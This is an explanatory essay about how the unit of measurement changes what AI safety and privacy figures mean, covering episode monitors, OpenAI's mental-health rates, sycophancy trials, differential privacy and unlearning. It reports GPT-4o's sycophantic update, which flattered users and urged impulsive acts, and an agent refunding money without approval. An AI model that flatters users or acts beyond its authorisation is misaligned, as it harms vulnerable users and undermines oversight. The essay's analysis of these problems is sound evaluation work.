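False alarms add up over an episode just as failures do. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless actions, independently, it will flag 22% of harmless 50-action episodes. A monitor that gives one verdict per episode avoids this accumulation, but most of its flags can still be false when bad episodes are rare. If one episode in 10,000 is bad, and the monitor catches 90% of bad episodes and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, only about one in 112 flagged episodes will be bad. OpenAI describes the same trade-off in detecting conversations about suicide or psychosis, where it accepts some false positives to catch enough of the real cases.

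An episode-level verdict also comes after the agent has finished. The shop can learn from it that $360 was refunded without approval, but only a check that runs before each refund and takes the earlier ones into account can stop the second payment.

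## Users: one person's conversations and one person's data

Many people return to a chatbot week after week, so even a failure rate per conversation doesn't give the share of people the chatbot fails. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of a mental health crisis or of unusual attachment to the chatbot, and the share of messages that contain such signs.

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
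|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07%, possible signs | 0.01%, possible signs |
| Suicide | 0.15%, explicit signs of planning or intent | 0.05%, explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15%, possibly heightened | 0.03%, possibly heightened |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% of them is 560,000 people (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). By the same calculation, 0.15% is 1.2 million.

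The rates per user are higher because one message is enough to count a person. When both rates use the same definition, multiplying the average number of messages per user by the ratio of the message rate to the user rate gives the average number of such messages per counted person. If the average user sends 35 messages a week, for example, each user with possible signs of psychosis or mania sends about 35 × 0.01/0.07 = 5 such messages on average. OpenAI rounded the rates, so the true figure could be from about two to eight.

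The suicide figures per user and per message use different definitions. The rate per user (0.15%) covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the rate per message (0.05%) also covers implicit signs and ideation, which means thinking about suicide without necessarily planning it. Some of those messages therefore probably come from people outside the 0.15%, so dividing one rate by the other would overestimate how many messages each person in the 0.15% sent.

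The rates per user also depend on the period. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the rate over a year is still 0.07% if they are always the same people, but 3.6% (52 × 0.07%) if they are different people every week, assuming that the same users stay active all year. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That range includes vulnerable people who show no signs in a given week, so it doesn't contradict the 0.07%.

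### People at risk who received a bad response

These estimates describe the users' condition, but don't give the share of people at risk who received at least one bad response. OpenAI's figures for the model's behaviour count responses. On a deliberately difficult test of over 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new version of GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's policy 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version.

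OpenAI estimated that the rate of responses falling short of its policy in real conversations about suicide and self-harm had dropped by 65%. It didn't report the old rate or the new one.

Even the rate of bad responses wouldn't be enough to work out how many people receive one. Suppose that each of the 1.2 million people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent gets ten relevant responses in a week, and 2% of those responses are bad. The number of people who receive at least one bad response could be anywhere from 24,000, if all ten of their responses are bad, to 240,000, if each bad response goes to a different person.

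To find out how many people at risk received at least one bad response, OpenAI would need to draw a random sample of them and grade every relevant response each person received over a stated period. It would also need to check some users its detection system had not flagged, because the detector and the chatbot may miss the same veiled hints, in which case the unflagged people would have received the worst answers. This study would be more intrusive than grading isolated messages, because reviewers would have to read much of each person's history.

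Reporters have counted people directly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that *The New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. These cases show that the problem can be severe, but they don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many similar cases the reporters missed.

### Harm that builds up over weeks

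Reviewing every response a person receives would still miss some harms. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister on twenty separate evenings. Each time, it sympathises and agrees that the sister was unfair, and she gradually stops phoning her sister. A reviewer could reasonably pass all twenty responses. The earlier formula for harms that take several failures does not apply, because the reviewer has found no failures. Tests of long conversations could also miss the problem, because she starts a new conversation each evening.

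An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made this kind of harm a practical concern. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. Such ratings are often useful, but they can favour agreeable responses. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

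Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to release the update based on the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

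OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Counting over users instead of responses would not have prevented the mistake. According to four employees who spoke to *The New York Times*, people in the A/B test were also more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI chose. Return rates are measured per user, but they supported the same choice as the ratings, presumably because people like returning to a chatbot that praises them. OpenAI needed to measure a different property, such as whether users were better off.

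Single responses were enough to reveal the flattery. Users complained right away, and one got an encouraging reply after mockingly proposing a "soggy cereal cafe". Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so OpenAI could probably have caught the most obvious flattery with a test of single responses. Such a test could not have measured what months of milder flattery do to people. Those effects still mattered after the rollback, because OpenAI restored its March version, one of the recent updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic.

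### A three-week trial

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o. The researchers asked participants with a chatbot to have 12 conversations over three weeks, on subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical approval could do harm.

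The sycophantic chatbot did best when judged by individual conversations. Its users felt more understood than users of the neutral chatbot, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. But over the three weeks, they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group). The two groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with other people.

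Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot changed what people compared their friends and family with. Participants felt more understood by people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points in the neutral group but only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. A statistical analysis linked this narrower gap to the lower satisfaction, but the trial did not vary the gap separately, so this explanation is less certain than the difference in satisfaction itself.

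The effect is small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. If scores in both groups follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The average doesn't show how many people the chatbot affected. Everyone's satisfaction might be 0.19 points lower, or one person in ten might be 1.9 points less satisfied and the rest unaffected. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The comparison with a neutral chatbot also doesn't show whether people would have been better off using no chatbot at all.

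In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each type of chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than other participants to say that it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. A developer that trains on immediate preferences could therefore unintentionally make a chatbot sycophantic.

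An earlier four-week trial with 981 people shows why random assignment matters. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and socialised less at the end, even after adjusting for their loneliness and socialising at the start. But participants chose how long to chat beyond a daily minimum of five minutes, so something else in their lives could have caused both the heavy use and the loneliness.

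Answers that are each harmless on their own can also add up to harmful help for one person. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* treats a pattern across conversations as a possible warning sign even when each message looks harmless.

### Differential privacy

A person can also appear many times in a model's training data. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much the trained model can depend on any one unit of that data, called the privacy unit. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the standard definition. A randomised training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible trained models,

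Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Two datasets are neighbours if one contains a privacy unit that the other lacks. The unit is a single record for a per-record guarantee and all of one user's records for a per-user guarantee. The formula is the same in both cases, so a value of ε means little unless the developer also states the unit.

If ε is 1 and δ is 0, including Ana's record can make training at most e (about 2.7) times as likely to produce a model that reveals her address. The guarantee also limits what an attacker can infer. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana's record was in the data can't justifiably raise that estimate above 73% after inspecting the model, or above 88% if ε is 2. A positive δ allows a small additional probability beyond the factor of e^ε.

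The limit holds for every possible record, however unusual. But it is a claim about many training runs, so developers can't verify it by examining the one model they release.

Developers usually achieve this with a modified training method called DP-SGD. At each step, the software calculates how each record in a batch would change the model and scales down any change that exceeds a fixed size. It then averages the changes and adds random noise. Because no record can contribute more than the fixed amount, the noise can hide whether any particular record was in the training data.

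### From one record to a person with many

Suppose Ana has k records and the guarantee is ε per record, with δ = 0. Let D₀ be the dataset with all her records, D₁ the same dataset with one of them removed, and so on down to Dₖ, which has none. Each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so one can apply the guarantee k times:

Pr[A(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[A(Dₖ) ∈ S]

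A guarantee of ε for one record therefore becomes kε for a person with k records, a rule called group privacy. With ε = 1 and k = 100, Ana's guarantee is 100, and the factor rises from 2.7 to e^100, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. Training could then make an event with a probability of one in 10⁴³ certain without breaking the guarantee, so the guarantee gives her no useful protection. To give her a guarantee of 1 this way, the developer would need ε = 0.01 per record, which requires much more noise.

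If δ is positive, it grows as well. Each step multiplies the previous allowance by e^ε and adds another δ, which makes the total

δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

Once this reaches 1, the guarantee rules nothing out, because no probability can exceed 1.

Chua and colleagues studied this problem using emails from the energy company Enron, treating each sender as a user. The dataset had 240,173 training records. The table applies the simple bound to their counts, assuming a guarantee of ε = 1 per record and δ = 0. The last column gives the highest estimate an attacker who started at 50% could justify.

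| Sender | Records | ε for the sender | Attacker's highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the fewest records | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| Average | 13.2 | 13.2 | 99.9998% |
| With the most records | 5,049 | 5,049 | Practically 100% |

A developer could correctly advertise ε = 1 for this dataset. Half of the senders would have a guarantee with an ε of 2 or lower, but the most prolific senders would have almost no guarantee.

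The simple bound somewhat overstates the loss because it has to hold for every differentially private method. Google Research's *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* reports that earlier conversions from records to users added orders of magnitude more noise than necessary. Chua and colleagues also used a tighter calculation designed for DP-SGD, but a person with more records still gets a weaker guarantee.

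### Training with the user as the unit

Chua and colleagues compared two ways of giving every user the same guarantee. One keeps at most k records per user and adds enough noise to hide k records. The other, user-wise DP-SGD, samples users instead of records at each training step. It averages the changes that each sampled user's records would make to the model and limits the size of that average, so a person with 5,000 emails has no more influence on a step than a person with two.

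The experiments fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on the Enron emails and on BookSum, a collection of book summaries, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The last row shows user-wise training with ten records per user and no privacy noise.

| Guarantee per user | Enron, capped records | Enron, user-wise | BookSum, capped records | BookSum, user-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
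| ε = 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| ε = 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |
| No privacy | – | 18.64 | – | 24.12 |

User-wise training usually performed slightly better, but the choice of method affected performance far less than guaranteeing privacy at all. On the Enron emails, even a weak guarantee of ε = 8 raised perplexity by about 50%.

A higher cap on records keeps more varied data but requires more noise. With ε = 1 and randomly chosen Enron emails, a cap of five records worked better than two or ten. With ε = 8, ten worked best. User-wise training has no such cap, and it worked best when the software joined all of a user's records and drew random chunks from them.

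BookSum doesn't include authors' names, so Chua and colleagues used the book as the privacy unit there. An author with three books would count as three units and have a weaker guarantee than an author with one.

Guarantees per user are practical when a company knows who wrote what and has enough users. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017), McMahan, Ramage and colleagues trained a model to predict the next word, as a phone keyboard does, on data from 763,430 users. They achieved ε = 4.6 per user with the same 17.5% accuracy as ordinary training, using about 60 times as much computation. They decided against converting a guarantee per record into one per user because one person may contribute many thousands of training examples, which would make the converted guarantee too weak.

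### Secrets in other people's text

Even a guarantee per user covers only the text one person wrote. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, object that a person's secrets often appear in what other people write. In their example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks her about custody of her children, then tells Charlie about the divorce. Removing everything Alice wrote leaves Bob's messages in the data, and removing her whole conversation with Bob still leaves his conversation with Charlie. Requests to delete a person's data face the same problem.

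Brown and colleagues found an Enron email in which an employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague. If the sender is the privacy unit, the guarantee covers her number as part of her husband's data. Once the colleague forwards it, the number is in two people's data and the guarantee for it weakens.

Group privacy applies to people as it does to records, so a guarantee of ε per user weakens to kε for a secret that k users have written about. More than 300 journalists worked for about a year on the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, before publishing anything. If a developer had trained a model on their emails with ε = 1 per user, the simple bound for the whole investigation would have been more than 300, even though the investigation was still secret.

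Brown and colleagues don't dispute the mathematics of differential privacy, which holds regardless of who knows what. They also accept that a person is better off if a developer uses it, and that actual leakage is often smaller than the bound. They object to describing the result as a guarantee of privacy. Ideally, the privacy unit would be the secret itself, but then somebody would have to identify every passage that reveals it, including Bob's question about custody. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people meant to make public.

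A model has to learn some facts that many people write about to be useful, as a defender of differential privacy could reply. But the training method can't separate widely known facts from widely shared secrets, since both appear in many people's text.

### The unit in VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, in September 2025 and described it as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, a much smaller unit than a person, with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*).

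Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short documents into single sequences, so a sequence doesn't correspond to one document or one person. It also sampled some documents more than once, up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate units under the guarantee. The table shows the group privacy formulas applied to information that appears in several sequences.

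| Sequences containing the information | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 7 | 14 | 0.00002 |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 |
| 13 | 26 | No guarantee, because the formula gives more than 1 |

Thirteen sequences contain about 13,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 English words, so the simple bound doesn't protect someone with that much writing in the training data. A tighter calculation would probably cover more sequences, but Google states the guarantee only for one sequence.

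The technical report's introduction goes further, saying that private training lets a model learn general patterns without being overly influenced by "any single document or user's data". The formal guarantee supports this at the stated strength only when everything from that document or user fits into one sequence and Google didn't sample it again.

Google's announcement, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), is more precise. Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many. They call the sequence a natural unit for this mixture of data and recommend a guarantee per user where data maps clearly to users. This defence of the sequence is reasonable for text from the web, where many authors are anonymous and pages quote one another. It wouldn't apply to a company training on its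 own customers' chats, because the company knows which account each message came from.

Even the per-sequence guarantee greatly reduced performance. VaultGemma answered 11.24% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.75% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy. Google considers VaultGemma comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier.

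Google also tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training text. The team took about a million samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no matches, even when they allowed small differences. By the rule of three, the rate for samples chosen this way is below about three in a million, if the samples are independent. But the test covered only copied wording, so it would not detect a model that had learned of Alice's divorce from a dozen people's messages and described it in new words.

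## Unlearning: records, facts, people and capabilities

Developers apply differential privacy during training. They use unlearning afterward to remove the effect of some of the training records, called the forget set. A developer can always delete these records from the dataset and retrain from scratch, but this is extremely expensive for a large language model, so researchers look for cheaper ways to get the same result or one close to it.

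### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning is exact if the new model has the same probability distribution as a retrained one. Let D be the training data, U the forget set, A the training procedure and R the unlearning method. For every set S of possible models,

Pr[R(A(D), U) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D∖U) ∈ S],

where D∖U is the data without the forget set. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance.

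Approximate unlearning, also known as certified unlearning, allows a difference, with the same two parameters as differential privacy:

Pr[R(A(D), U) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖U) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality must also hold with the two probabilities exchanged. In *Remember What You Want to Forget*, Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) use a variant for forget sets of up to m records. They compare the unlearning method's output after deleting U with its output when the model never trained on U and there is nothing to delete.

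Suppose Ana asks a company to delete her one record from its training data. After exact unlearning, the new model gives an investigator no evidence of whether the company ever trained on her record. Approximate unlearning allows as much evidence as differential privacy does with the same ε and δ. Both guarantees apply only to the new model, so they don't help against somebody who downloaded the old one. Neither restricts what the new model may write about Ana.

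Exact unlearning is easy for very simple models. If the "model" is the average w of n numbers, the developer can delete m of them by computing

w_new = n/(n − m) × (w − (sum of the deleted numbers)/n),

which is exactly the average of the rest. Neural networks have no such formula. A well-known exact method for them, SISA, divides the records at random into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each shard and lets the models vote. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. With 100 shards, one deletion means retraining one model, but 200 deletions at random would affect about 87 of them.

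Most unlearning methods for language models offer neither kind of guarantee. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removal, which eliminates the effect of training data on a model, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. It classifies most methods for generative AI as suppression.

### Many deletions at once

Deleting many records can make a model less accurate even if the unlearning is exact. Sekhari and colleagues illustrate this with coin flips. Suppose 1,000 people each report a fair coin flip as 0 or 1, half of them report 1, and the model is the average, 0.5. If 100 people who reported 1 withdraw, the average of the rest is 0.44. If 200 do, it is 0.375. The unlearning is exact in both cases, but the model is a worse estimate of the coin's probability of landing on 1.

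Sekhari and colleagues define a method's deletion capacity as the largest number of records it can delete, in the worst case, before the expected loss on new data is more than 0.01 above the lowest possible loss. In the coin example, where the loss is the squared error, the capacity is about 166. Their first theorem shows that for some problems, no method can delete more than a fixed fraction of the records and stay within this limit, even with access to all the remaining data.

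Their second theorem gives a method for convex losses (roughly, bowl-shaped ones, with no separate valleys to get stuck in) whose deletion capacity is at least

c × n√ε / (d ln(1/δ))^(1/4),

where n is the number of records, d is the number of parameters and c is a constant that depends on the loss. Using differential privacy alone and ignoring which records people want deleted gives a capacity that shrinks with √d. For 10,000 parameters, the number of parameters divides the capacity by 10 in the first case and by 100 in the second.

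The method stores a summary of the loss function's curvature during training. When deletion requests arrive, it uses this summary to estimate where training would have ended without the deleted records, then adds noise to hide the error in the estimate. The bound on that error is proportional to (m/n)², where m is the number of deleted records and n is the number of training records, so deleting twice as many records requires four times as much noise.

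Later papers settled some of the open questions. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) established exactly how capacity scales for methods based on differential privacy. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) showed that capacity need not shrink as the number of parameters grows. But Sekhari and colleagues' theorem assumes convex losses, which large neural networks don't have, so a language model's developer can't use it to calculate the model's capacity.

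The stored summary matters because a trained model may not contain enough information to unlearn from. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that different datasets can produce the same model but require very different models after the same deletion. For example, the datasets {1, 5, 9} and {4, 5, 9} both have a median of 5, but without the 9 their medians are 3 and 4.5. A developer who kept only the 5 and the request to delete the 9 couldn't tell which new median is right. A model designed to unlearn without its training data may therefore have to retain more about that data than an ordinary model does, which is a problem if the purpose of unlearning is privacy.

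### Requests that depend on the model

People may ask for their data to be deleted because of what a published model reveals about them. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) showed that such requests can break a deletion guarantee that holds perfectly when requests are made without looking at the model.

Their counterexample uses SISA with three shards. Suppose the dataset contains two copies of each of 3,000 different records. Each shard's model is a lookup table that gives the right answer for records in its own shard and a blank for all others. The majority vote is right about a record only if its two copies landed in different shards, which happens about two thirds of the time.

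Suppose the owners of all the records that the vote gets right see this and ask for deletion. About 1,000 pairs remain, each with both copies in the same shard. Two of the three models give a blank for every remaining record, so the vote is always wrong. Retraining the affected models doesn't help, because SISA leaves the remaining records in their old shards. If the developer retrained from scratch, it would divide the records afresh and the vote would be right about two thirds of them.

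Gupta and colleagues define unlearning for sequences of requests with a one-sided bound. At every step, with probability at least 1 − γ over the requests, the probability that unlearning produces a model in any given set must be at most e^α times the probability under retraining, plus β. They use the counterexample to prove that when β and γ are below 1/4, SISA can fail this definition however large α is. When the requests are fixed in advance, SISA satisfies the definition with all three parameters at zero.

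The attack also worked on neural networks that classify images. A network tends to be overconfident about images it trained on, so Gupta and colleagues could guess which shard an image was in and delete mainly from half of the shards. The models for those shards then fell below the others in accuracy more often than they would have after retraining.

They also proved that a guarantee for requests fixed in advance carries over to adaptive requests if the developer publishes only outputs that are differentially private with respect to the method's random choices, such as the division into shards. But they acknowledge that the theorem's constants are too weak to be useful in most realistic settings. In their experiments, modest noise during training defeated the attack, but this doesn't show that other attacks would fail. Adaptive requests don't pose this problem for methods that use no randomness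 or draw it only after a request arrives.

*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives an example in which a company processes all its deletion requests together and publishes a final model that reproduces Bob's personal information. Unlike Alice in a companion example, Bob cannot respond to the effects of other people's deletions, because the company has already published the model. He would be worse off even if the company had unlearned every record it was asked to.

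### What the remaining records state or imply

Even perfect removal of a record leaves everything that other records say about the same subject. Suppose the forget set contains the only record stating that Ana was born in 1990. The remaining data includes three other records:

- Ana turned 30 in 2020.
- Ana is two years older than Ben.
- Ben was born in 1992.

The first record implies Ana's birth year by itself, and the other two imply it together. To stop anyone from working it out, the developer has to delete the first record and at least one of the others. Deleting the third would also remove a fact about Ben, who didn't ask for any deletion. In general, the developer has to delete at least one record from every group that implies the fact, and finding all such groups in a large training set is probably hopeless. A retrained model that answers "1990" would still satisfy the definition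 of exact unlearning.

The inference can also be statistical. Bogen and colleagues describe a case in which a developer removes one person's records but keeps those of similar people. When a user supplies the person's address and demographic details, the model combines them with what it learned from the other records to reveal something about the person's health. A model might even produce a deleted phone number because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

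Similarly, the image generator CommonCanvas can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse even though its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences. The training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did contain people's own photographs, for example from Disney World. Removing those photographs too might not be enough, and it's unclear where the developers should stop. For Spiderman, Bogen and colleagues point out that deleting everything related to comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue might work but would also remove a lot that nobody wanted to target.

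Capabilities are even harder to trace to particular records. A student can derive formulas for toxic molecules from a school chemistry course, so no particular page of the textbook contains the dangerous knowledge. A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt and have the model reason about it. Bogen and colleagues cite work in which researchers made a model unlearn hazardous biology, then restored the capability by training the model further on unrelated, harmless text. This suggests that the unlearning had mostly suppressed the capability rather than removed it.

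Defenders of removing records can reply that removal is sometimes what the person wants. If Ana objects to a company using her data without her consent, removing her records and retraining the model meets her objection, even if the model can still guess her age from other people's data. Bogen and colleagues accept this for some deletion requests.

### Whom the right to erasure protects

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals the right, with exceptions, to have personal data about them erased. The personal data about one person is a different unit from a single training record or everything one user wrote.

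Companies usually organise customer data by account, but training sets rarely record whom each item concerns. Bogen and colleagues ask what a company should do when somebody wants their photographs removed from an image model's training data. The company could delete only photographs of that person alone, or also family pictures, or every picture in which the person appears, even walking past in the background.

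Lawyers still disagree about whether and how Article 17 applies to trained models. In 2020 draft guidance quoted by Gupta and colleagues, the UK's data protection regulator warned that erasure might be impossible without retraining or deleting the model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required a photo storage company to delete the data of users who had closed their accounts and the models derived from that data. Deleting the whole model avoids having to find each person's influence on it, but everyone else loses the model too.

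Suppression may be enough in some cases. In a 2019 case, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove links from search results in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. But California's privacy regulators treat an inference about a consumer as personal information when a company uses it to build a profile. A company could satisfy a deletion request for Ana's original records and still have obligations to her if its model infers something about her health and the company stores the result.

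### Why the most likely answer misleads

Developers usually test suppression by asking a model questions about the forget set. Most tests use greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely next token, so the model gives only one answer to each question. Ordinary chatbots use random sampling, so an answer that greedy decoding never produces may still appear in one sample out of fifty.

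Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, propose measuring the leakiest of k samples. If S₁ to Sₖ are scores between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten answer each sample contains, then

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)],

averaged over the questions. When a sample either leaks or doesn't, leak@k is simply the chance of at least one leak in k samples.

Taking exactly k samples and recording the highest score gives a correct estimate on average, but a noisy one. Reisizadeh and colleagues draw n = 200 samples per question and average over every possible choice of k from them. With the scores sorted from lowest, s₁, to highest, sₙ, their estimator simplifies to

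estimate = Σ sⱼ × C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k),

where the fraction is the chance that sⱼ is the highest of k scores picked at random. For scores of 0 and 1, this is the formula given earlier for an attacker's k attempts. If 3 of the 200 samples leak, the estimate is 1.5% for one sample and 95% for 128.

They tested models on three benchmarks:

- TOFU contains 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. The model has to forget 20 of the authors, which accounts for 400 questions. Another language model judges whether each response implies the correct answer.
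- MUSE-News asks about BBC news articles. The score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response.
- WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, in this case of biology, with multiple-choice questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues also asked for free-form answers.

One common method, negative preference optimization (NPO), penalises a model for giving the forgotten answers a high probability relative to the original model. On TOFU, greedy decoding leaked the answer to 19.0% of questions after NPO, and the average over random samples was 20.5%. These rates are close because two large differences nearly cancel out. Questions that did not leak under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of random samples, while those that did leak under greedy decoding leaked in only 62.4%.

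An unlearned model can retain most of an answer but not produce it under greedy decoding, because the first token has become unlikely. One question was about the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, which was £45.50. The unlearned model gave the first digit a probability of about 18%, but after that digit, the probabilities of later characters rose to 64% and then 86%. These figures illustrate the effect but come from only two leaking samples.

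The table shows leak@k on TOFU with fully random sampling. The last column is the average score on questions about the authors the model should remember.

| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
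| RULE, the paper's own method | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

NPO's leakage rises from 0.206 for one sample to 0.745 for the leakiest of 128 samples. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting.

### Leaking without having learned

The second row of the table complicates this conclusion. The retrained model's score rises from 0.169 to 0.622, although it was never trained on the 20 authors, who exist only in the benchmark. The rise can't come from memorization, so much of what the test counts as leakage must have another source, most likely lucky guesses.

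Some of the answers are easy to guess. One question asks how an author classifies themselves "in regard to gender identity", and the correct answer is that the author is part of the LGBTQ+ community. Similarly, a MUSE-News question asks which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. The retrained model's greedy answer was nonsense, but one of its 64 samples gave the right number, 669. Anyone who knows the old number could plausibly guess this, although another news article in the training data might also have helped the model.

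The judge's mistakes also add up over samples, as they do over repeated attacks. If the judge raised false alarms at random on 1% of samples, leak@128 would be 72% without any real leak. Reisizadeh and colleagues don't report the judge's error rate over large numbers of samples, so readers can't separate its mistakes from guesses.

One way to allow for both is to use the retrained model as the baseline. At 128 samples, the original model scores 0.264 above the baseline and NPO scores 0.123 above, so NPO has removed about 53% of the excess. With one sample, it has removed about 69%. These figures are rough, because a model may retain some answers and guess others less often than the retrained model does. Still, they support the conclusion that NPO removes part of what it should, which is more moderate than what 0.745 alone suggests.

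Greedy decoding makes NPO look worse on this comparison than random sampling does. With greedy decoding, leakage is 8.3% for the retrained model and 19.0% for NPO, a gap of 10.7 percentage points. With random sampling, average leakage is 16.8% and 20.5%, a gap of 3.7 points.

Whether 0.622 is a good score depends on the definition of unlearning. If the aim is to match a retrained model, 0.622 is the ideal score, and a model that leaks much less has also failed. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model with no information about it would give each answer half the time. If an unlearned model never gives the right answer in 128 samples, the user can infer that the right answer is the other one. Matching the retrained model's average isn't sufficient either, because exact unlearning requires the same distribution of answers to every question.

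If the aim is to keep certain content out of the outputs, the retrained model fails, even though its developer removed every record. How much this matters depends on whether a user can tell which guess is right. A user who gets 128 different phone numbers for Ana has learned little unless they can check them, but one who gets the same number 60 times has probably found hers. Both cases get the same leak@k score because the metric counts only the best sample. It is therefore a better measure for answers a user can easily check, such as a password or working code.

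### Training against the leaks

RULE, the method in the last row, repeats the unlearning on the model's own leaks. On TOFU, the developer samples 20 responses to each forget-set question, adds those that leak to the forget set and trains the model again. Three rounds, including the initial unlearning, take about two hours for a model with one billion parameters. Leakage at 128 samples falls to 0.041, and the model answers questions about the remaining authors better than any other model in the comparison.

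The TOFU result probably overstates how well RULE works, because RULE trains on the test's own questions and selects leaks with the test's own score. A user who asked about the authors in different words, or asked for a story about them, might get more information about them. The paper also reports a stability check over 25 random seeds, but its figures (0.83 at 128 samples) match those of GradDiff, the simpler method that RULE builds on, so the table appears to be mislabelled.

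On MUSE-News, the training and test questions don't overlap, and the improvement is much smaller. RULE's leakage is 0.15 for one sample, compared with 0.12 for BLUR-NPO, and 0.68 for the leakiest of 128 samples, compared with 0.79. RULE's score on the news it should remember is 0.20, down from 0.32 for the original model. The MUSE-News results table doesn't include a retrained model, so some of the 0.68 may again come from guessing.

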